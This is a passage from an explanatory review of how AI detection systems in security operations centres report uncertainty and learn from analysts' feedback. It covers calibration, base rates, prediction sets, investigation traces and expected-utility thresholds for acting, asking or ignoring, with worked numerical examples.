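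*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, recommends labels such as "conflicting signals", "out-of-distribution" and "data missing" alongside the score. If logs are missing, the remedy is to restore them or look for evidence elsewhere. Software can detect missing logs fairly easily by checking when each source last sent anything. Unfamiliar cases are harder to detect because a classifier can misclassify them with high confidence.

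In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested models that screen web requests and escalate suspicious ones, each time leaving one of seven families of attack out of the training data. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's own folder. ModernBERT, a small language model that they trained as a detector, escalated 99.8% of traversal attacks when its training data included that family, but only 55% of the same attacks when it didn't. Across ten training runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a less than 5% chance of being malicious, so an analyst would have seen them confidently labelled harmless.

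The researchers also used a separate novelty signal, escalating requests that lay far from the training examples in the model's internal representation. In one run this raised the share of traversal attacks escalated from 81% to 87%, with the same amount of harmless traffic escalated, but it made little difference for the other families. Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. The attacks are public, however, so they may have been in these models' training data.

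### When "no sign of attack" means little

An empty search result looks the same whether nothing happened or the server recorded nothing. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a stolen password at 70% and searches the mail logs for signs of a thief, such as a new forwarding rule. Say the search would find something suspicious in 80% of thefts and 5% of innocent logins. If it finds nothing, the chance of theft falls to

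(0.7 × 0.20) / (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 33%.

But if the mail server stopped sending logs before the login, the search would find nothing in either case, and the chance stays at 70%. If the logs cover only half the relevant period, the search is half as likely to find anything, and the chance falls to 59%. If the system reports "no suspicious mail activity" in all these situations, the analyst can't tell whether the chance is 33%, 59% or 70%.

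*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* warns that gaps in the logs lead analysts to assume that nothing is wrong, and recommends flagging missing data. Intruders can delete or suppress logs, so a gap can itself be a reason for suspicion.

Some designers write this caution into a language model's instructions. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the prompt for the agent that makes the final decision includes the rule that a lack of corroborating events is not enough to close an alert. To close one, the agent must either identify a harmless explanation or find nothing suspicious in the alert itself. This rule is easier to apply if the agent also receives a list of the logs that were unavailable.

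### Calibration, with a worked example

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the alerts given an 80% chance of being attacks are attacks. Expected calibration error measures how far a system falls short. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Applied to the probability of an attack, it becomes

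ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |observed shareₖ − stated probabilityₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of alerts in group k and N is the total.

Take 200 test alerts, of which 100 are attacks:

| Stated probability | Alerts | Attacks | Observed share | Gap (points) | Probability after scaling | New gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 12.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 | 50% | 5 |
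| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 15 | 75% | 0 |

The error is 0.4 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 percentage points. The system is overconfident in both directions, since more than 10% of its "10%" alerts are attacks and fewer than 90% of its "90%" alerts are.

Temperature scaling is a common fix for this pattern. It converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts back. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of cases with known answers. Any T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%. For this table the best value is about 1.9, but 2 makes the arithmetic easy, because halving the logarithm is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated 10% becomes 25%, and 50% doesn't change. The calibration error falls from 12 points to 2.

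Scaling doesn't change the order of the alerts, so an attack that ranked below a thousand harmless logins still ranks below them. But it can change how many cases a system decides. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a medical study of lung nodules, a related method halved the calibration error of a language model's stated confidence. The share of cases the model decided rose from 65% to 77%, with almost no change in the quality of the decisions.

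With language models, it also matters which confidence measure the interface displays. A model can state its confidence in words, or software can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to its output. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. Calibration also varies widely between models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models that choose actions for software agents outside SOC work and found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6%. The model with the largest error was underconfident, averaging 51% confidence although it was right 78% of the time.

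A system can have a low calibration error and still have serious faults. If it gave every alert in the table a 50% chance, its error would be zero, but it would be useless for deciding which alert to open. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration doesn't guarantee that a system can tell right answers from wrong ones. Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a model that classifies sessions in system logs as normal or anomalous. The model was confident about 98% of sessions and wrong about only 2% of those, but its confident errors were 2,105 missed anomalies and 84 false alarms.

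Calibration also requires correct labels, which security datasets may lack. In a study of computer memory snapshots, Chudasama and colleagues found that a set of ordinary detection rules flagged every supposedly clean machine in the two groups they checked, 15 out of 15 and 18 out of 18. The rules may have been wrong, or some machines may have been infected, but nobody had verified that the machines were clean. Calibrating a model on such data fits its confidence to labels that may be wrong.

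### Calibrated at the wrong base rate

In the worked example half the alerts are attacks, as in many test sets. At the Illinois SOC it was about 1 in 10,000. Calibration doesn't survive that change. If p is the share of attacks in the SOC, then

odds in the SOC = odds on the balanced test set × p / (1 − p).

When a detector is calibrated on a balanced set of attacks and benign cases, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a case is an attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues note that where only one case in a thousand is an attack, the same score means a probability of 0.9%. At one in 10,000, the probability is 0.09%, so an interface that still displays "90%" overstates it a thousandfold, even if its developers truthfully report excellent calibration.

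The formula fixes this if attacks and harmless alerts look the same in the SOC as in the test set, and only their proportions differ. Checking the corrected probabilities is harder. If the system gives each alert in a group a 0.1% chance of being an attack, analysts would have to investigate 1,000 alerts they would normally close quickly to expect to find one attack.

Recalibration doesn't help much with unfamiliar attacks either. When Kisielewicz and colleagues tried temperature scaling and another standard method, the detectors they had trained still gave 20–33% of attacks from unfamiliar families less than a 5% probability of being attacks. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which tested commercial and other decision models on six datasets, advises validating them on the task at hand, which for a SOC means its own alerts, instead of assuming that they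 are calibrated everywhere.

### Prediction sets

Instead of a number, a system can report every verdict that remains plausible. If this prediction set contains only "attack" or only "harmless", the system can act on it. If it contains both, the system defers to a person. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the standard method, which for a 95% target could run as follows:

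1. Collect 199 alerts with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct verdict.
3. Sort the scores and find the 190th smallest, since 190 is 95% of 199 + 1. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new alert, include every verdict with a misfit of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.

The clerk's login is rated 70% attack and 30% harmless, so the set contains both verdicts and the case goes to an analyst. If an alert is rated 90% attack and 10% harmless, the set contains only "attack".

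The method guarantees that sets contain the correct verdict at least 95% of the time on average with any model, as long as new alerts resemble the 199 alerts, but it does not guarantee 95% for this particular login. An average is also a poor target when attacks are rare, because a system that always answered "harmless" would be correct for 99.99% of alerts and miss every attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for attacks, so that the system should close no more than 5% of them. ModernBERT closed 1.2% of attacks from familiar families, but it closed 65% of path traversal attacks when that family was removed from its training data. This did not violate the guarantee, which applies only when new attacks resemble the old ones, but attackers have every reason to use attacks that don't.

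A system can also meet an error limit by deciding almost nothing. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, shows this with a simple identity:

share of all alerts decided wrongly = share decided × error rate among those decided.

A system can meet a 5% error limit by deciding only 5% of alerts and getting them all wrong, or by deciding none. Li therefore also requires a minimum share of automatic decisions. In tests on three intrusion datasets, six language models had to match attacks to one of four techniques. The error stayed within its limit in 90% of configurations, and the systems correctly handled 83% of alerts on average.

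Other studies have had worse results. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), a medical study, the prediction sets contained the correct outcome close to 90% of the time, but 73% of them contained both possible outcomes. Chudasama and colleagues' memory-snapshot system, which used other methods, sent 97.7% of cases to analysts. It still sent 95.3% with all its uncertainty checks switched off, so the checks were not the main cause.

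It isn't clear that analysts would make better use of a set of possible labels than of a calibrated probability. Hullman and colleagues observe that a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. A login with a 25% chance of being an attack and one with a 75% chance could both get the set "attack or harmless", and an analyst with time to investigate only one would want to know which was more likely to be an attack.

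### An explicit "uncertain" verdict

Language-model systems often offer "uncertain" as a third verdict. A prominent example is the system described in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), which Help Net Security covered the same year in *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*. In the first step, a call to a language model chooses up to four prepared database queries, can write one of its own, and picks keywords for searching text logs. Software then runs the searches. A second call summarises the results, and a third returns "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or sends the case back for one more round.

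The researchers invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of real log data from a test network. One set of logs covered an attack on a web server, including scanning, password guessing and a break-in, and the other covered a quiet period. Each of four inexpensive models ran 100 times on each set, and no analysts took part.

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Quiet period left uncertain | Quiet period sent for a second round |
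|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 48% | 35% |

With the workflow, the models detected the attack in 93% of runs on average. Without it, when they received only the alert and a summary of the network logs, they never called the attack malicious. The paper's results show that most of these baseline verdicts were "uncertain" (100% for GPT-5-mini, 99% for Claude and 65% for Qwen), although its text describes them as "benign". A SOC that sends uncertain cases to analysts would not have missed those attacks. Only Gemma called the attack benign every time without the workflow, and it usually caught the attack with it. For GPT-5-mini and Claude, the workflow mainly replaced "uncertain" with a correct answer.

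The quiet period matters more for workload because nearly all of a SOC's alerts are harmless. On average, the models gave an uncertain verdict for this period in 43% of runs. GPT-5-mini, the best at detecting the attack, did so in every run, almost always after a second round of queries. As Help Net Security noted, it would therefore send every false alarm to an analyst, though the analyst would also receive the evidence it had gathered. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that uncertain verdicts are better than wrong ones. That is reasonable for a single alert, but a system that never closes harmless alerts leaves analysts with just as many to review.

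The 100 runs measure how consistently each model handled the same two sets of logs, and the models could perform very differently on other attacks. The "uncertain" verdict can mean ambiguous evidence, unfamiliar activity or missing logs, so the analyst who takes over the case has to work out which applies.

### Matching confidence to the cost of errors

An analyst who sees a calibrated 15% probability of an attack still has to decide whether that is high enough to investigate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes displaying the probability with a label for high, medium or low uncertainty and a recommendation based on how bad each kind of error is. The paper assumes that a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it has an expected loss of 10 × p, and escalating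 it has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p). Escalating has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the display recommends escalating any alert above that threshold.

One advantage of an explicit rule for weighing errors is that the system doesn't rely on a language model to account for their consequences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that raising the penalty for a wrong answer did not make models decline to answer more often.

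Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, with two conventional classifiers. No people took part. Fixed rules stood in for analysts, and a study with 40 participants is only planned. The results for one classifier, a random forest, were:

| Simulated display | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Raw score of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
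| Raw confidence | Raw score of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Cost-aligned | Calibrated probability of at least 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Missed attacks almost disappear, but the simulation assumes that a better display changes the analyst's behaviour. The researchers programmed the simulated analyst to escalate at 70% with one display and at 9.1% with another. Lowering the threshold on the same scores never increases the number of missed attacks. Calibration may also have helped, but no condition applied the 9.1% threshold to the raw scores, so calibration's share of the improvement is unknown.

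The uncertainty labels also don't fit the cost rule. The display marks alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and escalates them as a precaution, but the cost rule already escalates anything above 9.1%, so the precaution never changes a decision. An alert at 10% is labelled "low uncertainty", even though it is just above the point where the advice changes. Tying confidence to costs is sound in principle, but this study offers no evidence that analysts would follow the advice. More than half of the benchmark's test records are attacks, so a SOC would also have to correct the probabilities for its own base rate before using any such threshold.

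### Do people decide better when they see the confidence?

Security research offers little direct evidence. In Rajhans's experiment, the confidence display gave the lowest accuracy of four explanation styles, but there was no comparison group without an explanation. The other studies with human participants come from outside security.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to only about 50% after they saw its answers, well below what they would have achieved by copying them. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer. They evidently kept their own wrong answers despite having been told the AI's overall accuracy.

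In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty about an individual case was high. Explaining the source of the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI, compared with explaining its verdict or explaining nothing. However, people may reject some confident verdicts, as the title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) states. This could be relevant when a system accuses an employee's account of malicious activity.

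*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment. In it, 272 people online judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Each person made 40 judgments, either alone or with an AI that was right in 32 of them. One group also saw the AI's confidence in each case. Another saw its strengths and weaknesses, shown as its accuracy for similar people. The researchers estimated this accuracy with a second model trained to find the AI's mistakes.

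| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's verdict only | 79.0% |
| Verdict and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Verdict and confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Verdict and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also scored above the AI's 80%, which suggests complementarity, where person and machine together outperform either alone. But the gain over the AI was at most one extra correct judgment in 40. Participants also found out after each judgment whether they had been right, which helps people learn when to trust a system, but analysts seldom get such feedback on the alerts they close.

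The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that half had suitably low confidence and half had misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the verdict, both groups with case-by-case information followed the wrong answers less often when the AI's confidence was low and more often when it was high. An analyst would face a situation like the second if the system displayed a probability below 5% for a new kind of attack.

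## How the analyst's reasoning reaches the system

An analyst who sees that a high-confidence score is wrong can correct it for that case, but the system will repeat the mistake on the next one unless it receives the correction in a form it can use. The simplest form is the status she selects when she closes the alert.

### What one closed alert can teach

Suppose the analyst handling the clerk's login checks the device, searches the mail logs, finds a travel booking for a conference and closes the alert as benign. She could disclose six things about the case, listed here roughly in order of how much information they give the system. One is an investigation trace, a record of what she looked at, in what order, and what she concluded.

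| Disclosure | In the clerk's case | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Closed, benign" | This login was probably harmless |
| Label with confidence | "Benign, 80% sure" | How much weight to give the label |
| Reason | "At a conference there until Friday, according to the travel booking" | Which fact settled the case, and when it stops applying |
| Investigation trace | Device, mail logs, travel booking; payment system not opened | What to fetch for the next such login, and what nobody checked |
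| Current hypothesis | "Probably travelling; if not, a thief would go for the mailbox" | What to look for while the case is open |
| Business constraint | "Don't lock this account before Thursday's supplier payments" | Which response would do harm even if the verdict is right |

The system can learn something false if it receives only the analyst's label. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the clerk's login is a theft because seven of ten earlier logins from a new country on a new device were thefts. None of those ten had a travel booking. During conference season, analysts close 20 more logins from new countries on new devices as benign because each has a booking. With only the labels, the system now counts 7 thefts in 30 logins and lowers its estimate to 23%. If it raises alerts only above 50%, the next thief who signs in this way won't trigger one.

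If the analysts were only 80% sure of each closure and recorded that, the system could count each closure as a fifth of a theft. Its estimate would then be 11 in 30, or 37%, which is still too low for an alert. If the system had the reason for each closure, it could put logins that have a booking in a separate group, and its estimate for a login without one would stay at 70%.

"Closed, benign" is also ambiguous. The analyst may have found the booking, seen a failed attack, looked for logs that were missing, or guessed at the end of a shift. Ndichu and colleagues formally distinguish an alert's true status, the analyst's label, and the case where the analyst made no decision. A database with one "closed" status merges all three. If the alert was a benign trigger, the detector correctly identified the login as unusual, so counting the closure as a detection error trains the detector to overlook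 logins it should flag.

An analyst's reason helps only if the system can use it. A classifier with no input for travel data can't use a note about a travel booking, though its maintainers can learn from the note which data source to connect. A language model can read the note if someone includes it in the prompt. Traces of what the analyst opened take less effort than notes because software can record most of them, but they don't show why the analyst opened each item.

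The order in the table isn't strict. A hypothesis is most useful before the analyst closes the case, when the system can still look for evidence against it. However, a language model may simply agree with the hypothesis. A business constraint doesn't help determine whether the login was a theft, but the system couldn't learn the constraint from any number of labels. In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) list other context that analysts consider and SOC tools often miss, including which assets the business most needs to protect, who its users are and which regulations apply.

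### AI2 and learning from labels

Early work concentrated on labels, because a system that looks only for unusual behaviour cannot distinguish the unusual behaviour that matters from the rest. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) describes this as a mismatch between what an algorithm identifies as an outlier and what its user considers an anomaly.

*AI2* (2016), by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues at MIT and the security company PatternEx, addressed the mismatch with a daily loop. Software computed 24 features for each user of a large web platform, such as the number of successful logins in the past day. Three outlier detectors scored how unusual each user's behaviour was, and a classifier trained on earlier labels scored how much it resembled known attacks. The analyst received a fixed number of cases, half ranked highest by the outlier detectors and half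 by the classifier, and labelled each as normal or as a type of attack. The system then retrained for the next day.

The test covered 12 weeks, 3.6 billion log lines and 318 known attacks. The attacks included account takeovers and new accounts opened with stolen cards. With 100 cases a day, outlier detection alone caught 42 attacks. AI2 caught 143 when it started without labels and 211 when it started with four weeks of old labels. With 200 cases a day, both methods caught 13% of attacks in the first week. In the last week, AI2 caught 87% and outlier detection caught 8%.

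The paper also reports a fivefold reduction in false positives, but that figure comes from comparing AI2 at 200 cases a day with outlier detection at 1,000. When both showed 200 cases a day, their false-positive rates in the last week were almost identical, at about 4.4%, because nearly every case either method showed was harmless. The labels helped AI2 find more attacks with the same amount of work.

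In this test, analysts disclosed their judgments to the system, but only as labels. The paper describes the 12 weeks both as a deployment and as a simulation, and gives no figures for analysts' time or labelling mistakes. It also measures success against reported attacks, and Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that any unreported attack therefore counts as legitimate activity.

In an example from MIT slides (2020), an analyst tagged 10 malicious events that had low outlier scores, and a model trained on the tags found 27 more in historical data. But only 10 or 20 positive labels are available a day, according to the slides, which list tags, text and code as possible ways to capture more from each analyst.

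Two of the AI2 researchers and a colleague later built a more interactive tool for analysts searching for new attacks, described in *eX2* (Arnaldo, Lam and Veeramachaneni, 2019). Other researchers used analysts' labels to shorten the alert queue. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) mentions AACT, which learned from analysts' past decisions and suppressed alerts it predicted were benign. AACT cut workload by over 60% in a real SOC, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it missed. The paper adds that such systems need frequent retraining and give analysts no way to discuss a decision.

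### Recording the investigation

A label records an analyst's conclusion but not the steps that led to it. *An Integrated Computer-Aided Cognitive Task Analysis Method for Tracing Cyber-Attack Analysis Processes* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that records those steps. It divides the work into actions, such as filtering a log; observations, which are the data the analyst selects as noteworthy; and hypotheses about what is happening. The tool captures actions and observations automatically. Analysts type in their hypotheses, and the tool links each one to the observations behind it. Analysts can later revise, confirm or reject their hypotheses.

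Thirteen professional analysts and 17 doctoral students used the tool for up to an hour each. They searched 239 intrusion alerts and 115,524 firewall log entries, which covered ten minutes of a competition dataset and contained three attacks. The experiment tested whether the tool could capture their reasoning, so no AI system learned from the traces or advised the participants.

In one trace, a professional analyst confirmed that machines inside the network were communicating with a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He then filtered the firewall log for port 21, which file transfers use, and found only blocked connections. So he tried port 22, which secure remote logins use, and found three successful connections, through which the attacker was stealing data. The label "malicious" would have recorded his conclusion but not this search, which a system could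 repeat the next time it finds a botnet.

The traces left out some of the reasoning. The researchers compared them with participants' written answers about their key evidence and thoughts, and matched all but 5 of 318 themes. The missing five were background knowledge and unstated assumptions, such as that network policy prohibited outbound connections. A system needs local facts like these to recognise benign triggers.

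A trace can also leave the analyst's conclusion unclear. One participant typed that a possible attack on the network's name server needed further exploration, then switched to another hypothesis and never returned to the first. He told the researchers in an interview that he had quickly dismissed the idea but had not entered that in the tool. A system that learned from this trace would have no record of whether he had rejected the hypothesis, forgotten it or run out of time. He was the only participant they interviewed about a trace, so the other 29 traces may contain similar gaps.

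The next step was to automate parts of the search. Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2016), in *Automate Cybersecurity Data Triage by Leveraging Human Analysts' Cognitive Process*, extracted rules from the traces of 29 professional analysts. They combined the rules into a state machine, a program that moves to its next step when the data meet a condition. According to Penn State's *New tool could reduce security analysts' workloads by automating data triage*, a 2019 paper from the project used 394 recorded operations to search for attack patterns in more than 23 million firewall log entries and 35,000 alerts. Those totals match the full competition dataset, so this was probably a larger test on the same scenario rather than on another network. The approach suits types of attack that analysts have already traced, and the researchers hoped it would give analysts more time for new ones.

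### ContextBuddy

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, use traces to suggest what an analyst should look at, and leave the verdict to the analyst. Their method has three steps:

1. Represent the investigation as a sequence of requests. The analyst starts with a few details of a network event and asks for one category of context at a time, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic. After each request she can ask for more or give a verdict. The trace records what she knew at each point and what she did next.
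2. Train a model to make the requests that analysts made in similar situations, which is called imitation learning. The most effective version trained two networks against each other. One produced sequences of requests, and the other tried to distinguish them from the analysts' traces, which pushed the first to produce more convincing sequences.
3. Suggest context for new alerts. In one-time mode, ContextBuddy proposes a set of categories at the start. In iterative mode, either side can begin, and the two take turns adding context until the analyst is ready to decide.

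Singh and colleagues had no suitable records from a SOC, so they trained software agents to classify events from two public datasets and used the agents' recorded requests as traces. The agents learned by trial and error from a points system. A correct and confident verdict earned a bonus of 10 points, and a verdict without any context lost 5. Each request deducted 0.02 points, but a new category of context earned 0.2, so requesting another new category always raised the score. An analyst with a hundred alerts waiting has a strong reason to stop earlier, and a model that imitates these agents won't learn when she would stop.

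With ContextBuddy's suggestions, the simulated analysts became more accurate on both datasets. They improved somewhat even when they accepted suggestions at random, so some of the gain may have come from seeing more data. In about 15 cases a suggestion turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in four of those the simulated analyst stopped recognising an attack.

The researchers then tested the trained system with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. ContextBuddy had finished learning, so it disclosed information to the participants but did not change in response to what they did. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions. Two were easy, one was a harmless event the underlying classifier had mistaken for an attack, and one was an attack it had missed.

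| | All features | One-time suggestions | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Confidence in own verdict | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Mental workload rating | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

With one-time suggestions, accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points, a relative gain of 32%, and time per alert fell by 45 seconds, or 24%. The paper reports these improvements as 21.1% and 24%, although the first is an absolute change and the second is relative.

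Both differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small. Thirteen people judged four alerts in each condition, and 34 of the 52 verdicts were correct with all features, compared with 45 with one-time suggestions. Seven of the 11 extra correct verdicts came from the harmless event that looked like an attack, which none of the 13 classified correctly when shown all features. The baseline also included Shapley explanations and statistics on past alerts, so the study tested whether a shorter selection of features helps beginners. It apparently does, but experienced analysts may already know which features to ignore.

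Iterative mode was no more accurate than the baseline, took almost as long and had the highest workload rating. Every participant used this mode last and on the same four alerts, so fatigue or harder alerts could explain the result, which makes it weak evidence against interaction. The mode was also less interactive than the design in step 3. Participants could switch between all the features and ContextBuddy's selection, and they described this as having two versions of the AI. When the versions disagreed, some participants followed ContextBuddy and others relied on their own reading of the full data. Singh and colleagues suggest that the mode may require more expertise, and plan to test the system with professional analysts.

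### Corrections in conversation

Language models let an analyst give a reason or an instruction in ordinary words while a case is open. Banstola and colleagues worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built an agent on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that they ran locally. One alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent relied on the alert's description and reports from VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious addresses and files. It classified the request as malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the researcher acting as analyst told it to check the actual traffic, the agent found that the request was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

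In this case the analyst corrected the system with an instruction, without retraining it. This is a single example from a test on eight tickets by the tool's developers, and the correction applied only to that ticket. The developers plan to let the system learn from past tickets. The standing instructions printed in the paper include general advice to inspect the contents of web traffic and avoid relying too heavily on VirusTotal, which shows one way to apply such a lesson to later tickets.

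Albanese and colleagues propose several ways to make corrections last. Engineers can write them into the model's instructions or store them in a collection that the model searches when a similar alert arrives. They can also retrain the model on reports that analysts have corrected, or on people's rankings of alternative answers. Instructions and stored notes support mutual transparency better, because an analyst can read them and delete any that are out of date. Retraining spreads the correction across the model's parameters, so nobody can easily check what the model learned from it.

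Their larger aim is to capture tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. They propose recording conversations between analysts and the model, and placing a researcher in the SOC to note what the conversations leave out. This is a position paper with a small case study, so the benefit is still a hypothesis. None of these projects has yet recorded working analysts' reasoning, trained a system on it and measured whether analysts then make better decisions.

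### When feedback is costly or wrong

Feedback takes time that analysts could spend on the next alert. At five minutes each, 200 cases a day in AI2 would take almost 17 hours, or about two full shifts. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, participants recorded six or seven hypotheses or updates on average, but they had a single task and no queue. To save analysts' time, Albanese and colleagues want to learn only from conversations that analysts need for the investigation anyway. They accept that this will miss some tacit knowledge, and rely on the researcher in the SOC to spend time recovering part of it.

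Analysts may also label the same alert differently. One might close the clerk's login as benign, while another escalates it because the clerk hasn't answered the phone. When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can spoil the training data. If 10 of 100,000 alerts come from attacks and analysts mark one in a thousand harmless alerts as an attack, the system receives about 100 false examples of attacks and at most 10 real ones. Tier 2 analysts will correct many of the false examples when they review escalated cases. But if analysts wrongly close 3 of the 10 real ones, probably nobody will reopen them, and the system will learn to treat such alerts as harmless. The papers on AI2, the trace tool and ContextBuddy don't measure how often two analysts disagree about the same alert, so they don't show how large this problem is.

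Wrong closures can also become harder to discover over time. If an analyst closes a theft as benign and the system learns from that label, it gives similar thefts lower scores. Fewer of them then reach analysts, who have fewer chances to correct the mistake. AI2 is partly protected because half of its cases come from outlier detectors that don't use the labels. A SOC could also have analysts review a random sample of suppressed alerts, but attacks are so rare that only a very large sample would be likely to contain one.

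Learning from conversations carries a similar risk. Albanese and colleagues warn that a model could reinforce or amplify analysts' biases, and propose that a researcher review each conversation before the model learns from it. A reviewer can remove obvious factual errors, but may not notice that an alert was wrongly closed if the decision looked reasonable to everyone at the time.

Suppression rules cause trouble when they outlast the circumstances they were written for. Suppose that during the conference an analyst tells the system to ignore foreign logins by the accounts team. The rule is sensible that week, but a month later the clerk is back in Leeds, two new people have joined the team, and the system still ignores any thief who signs in to one of their accounts from abroad. If the analyst had recorded the reason, the system could have limited the rule to one person and one country and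 ended it on Friday. Trained models can also go out of date, and Singh and colleagues expect to retrain ContextBuddy periodically.

Another problem is that traces detailed enough to teach a system can also be used to assess the analyst. They can show how long she took, which checks she skipped and which of her hypotheses were wrong. Zhong and colleagues present some of this as an advantage, since traces could make decisions more accountable and allow comparisons between strong and less experienced analysts. Singh and colleagues suggest logging which sources analysts consult in AI assistants, and when, to build a shared collection of traces. Neither paper reports whether analysts would accept such recording in their daily work.

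Analysts may resist being recorded. Albanese and colleagues recount that in earlier fieldwork, researchers had to work alongside SOC analysts and earn their trust before they could learn what the analysts knew. Software that records everyone from the first day skips the step of earning trust. Removing names, as the Sandia researchers did, helps less in a team of nine, where colleagues can often guess who worked the night shift. Analysts who expect a manager to read their traces might open extra logs for show and keep tentative hypotheses to themselves, and the system would then learn from traces that misrepresent how they work.

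## When the system should act, ask or stay silent

After a detection system estimates the probability of an attack, it can act on its own, ask an analyst or leave the alert alone. The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do and on how likely the analyst is to be right.

### An expected-utility rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this choice. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

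Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, and let u be the utility, or value, of each outcome. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted).

The same formula, with different utilities, gives a value for asking and for doing nothing, and the system picks the option with the highest value. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, so the best option changes only where lines cross. An unwanted question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted appointment, but a user who wants the appointment would prefer to get it without a question. This gives two thresholds, and the system does nothing when p is below the lower one, asks when p is between them, and acts when p is above the upper one.

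The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

### Isolating a server

Suppose an alert suggests that an intruder controls a server, and the system can isolate the server from the network. The following costs are invented, in thousands of dollars. Isolating a healthy server costs 20 in lost business, and ignoring an attack costs 200. Asking an analyst costs 1 for her time, plus 15 if the attack is real, because the intruder does more damage while the system waits. Assume for now that she is always right. The expected costs are:

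- Ignore: 200p
- Ask: 1 + 15p
- Isolate: 20 × (1 − p)

Ignoring and asking have the same expected loss when 200p = 1 + 15p, which gives p = 1/185, or about 0.5%. Asking and isolating have the same expected loss when 1 + 15p = 20 − 20p, which gives p = 19/35, or about 54%. The system should therefore ignore the alert when p is below 0.5%, ask when p is between 0.5% and 54%, and isolate the server when p is above 54%. When p is 10%, for example, the expected loss is 20 for ignoring, 18 for isolating and 2.5 for asking.

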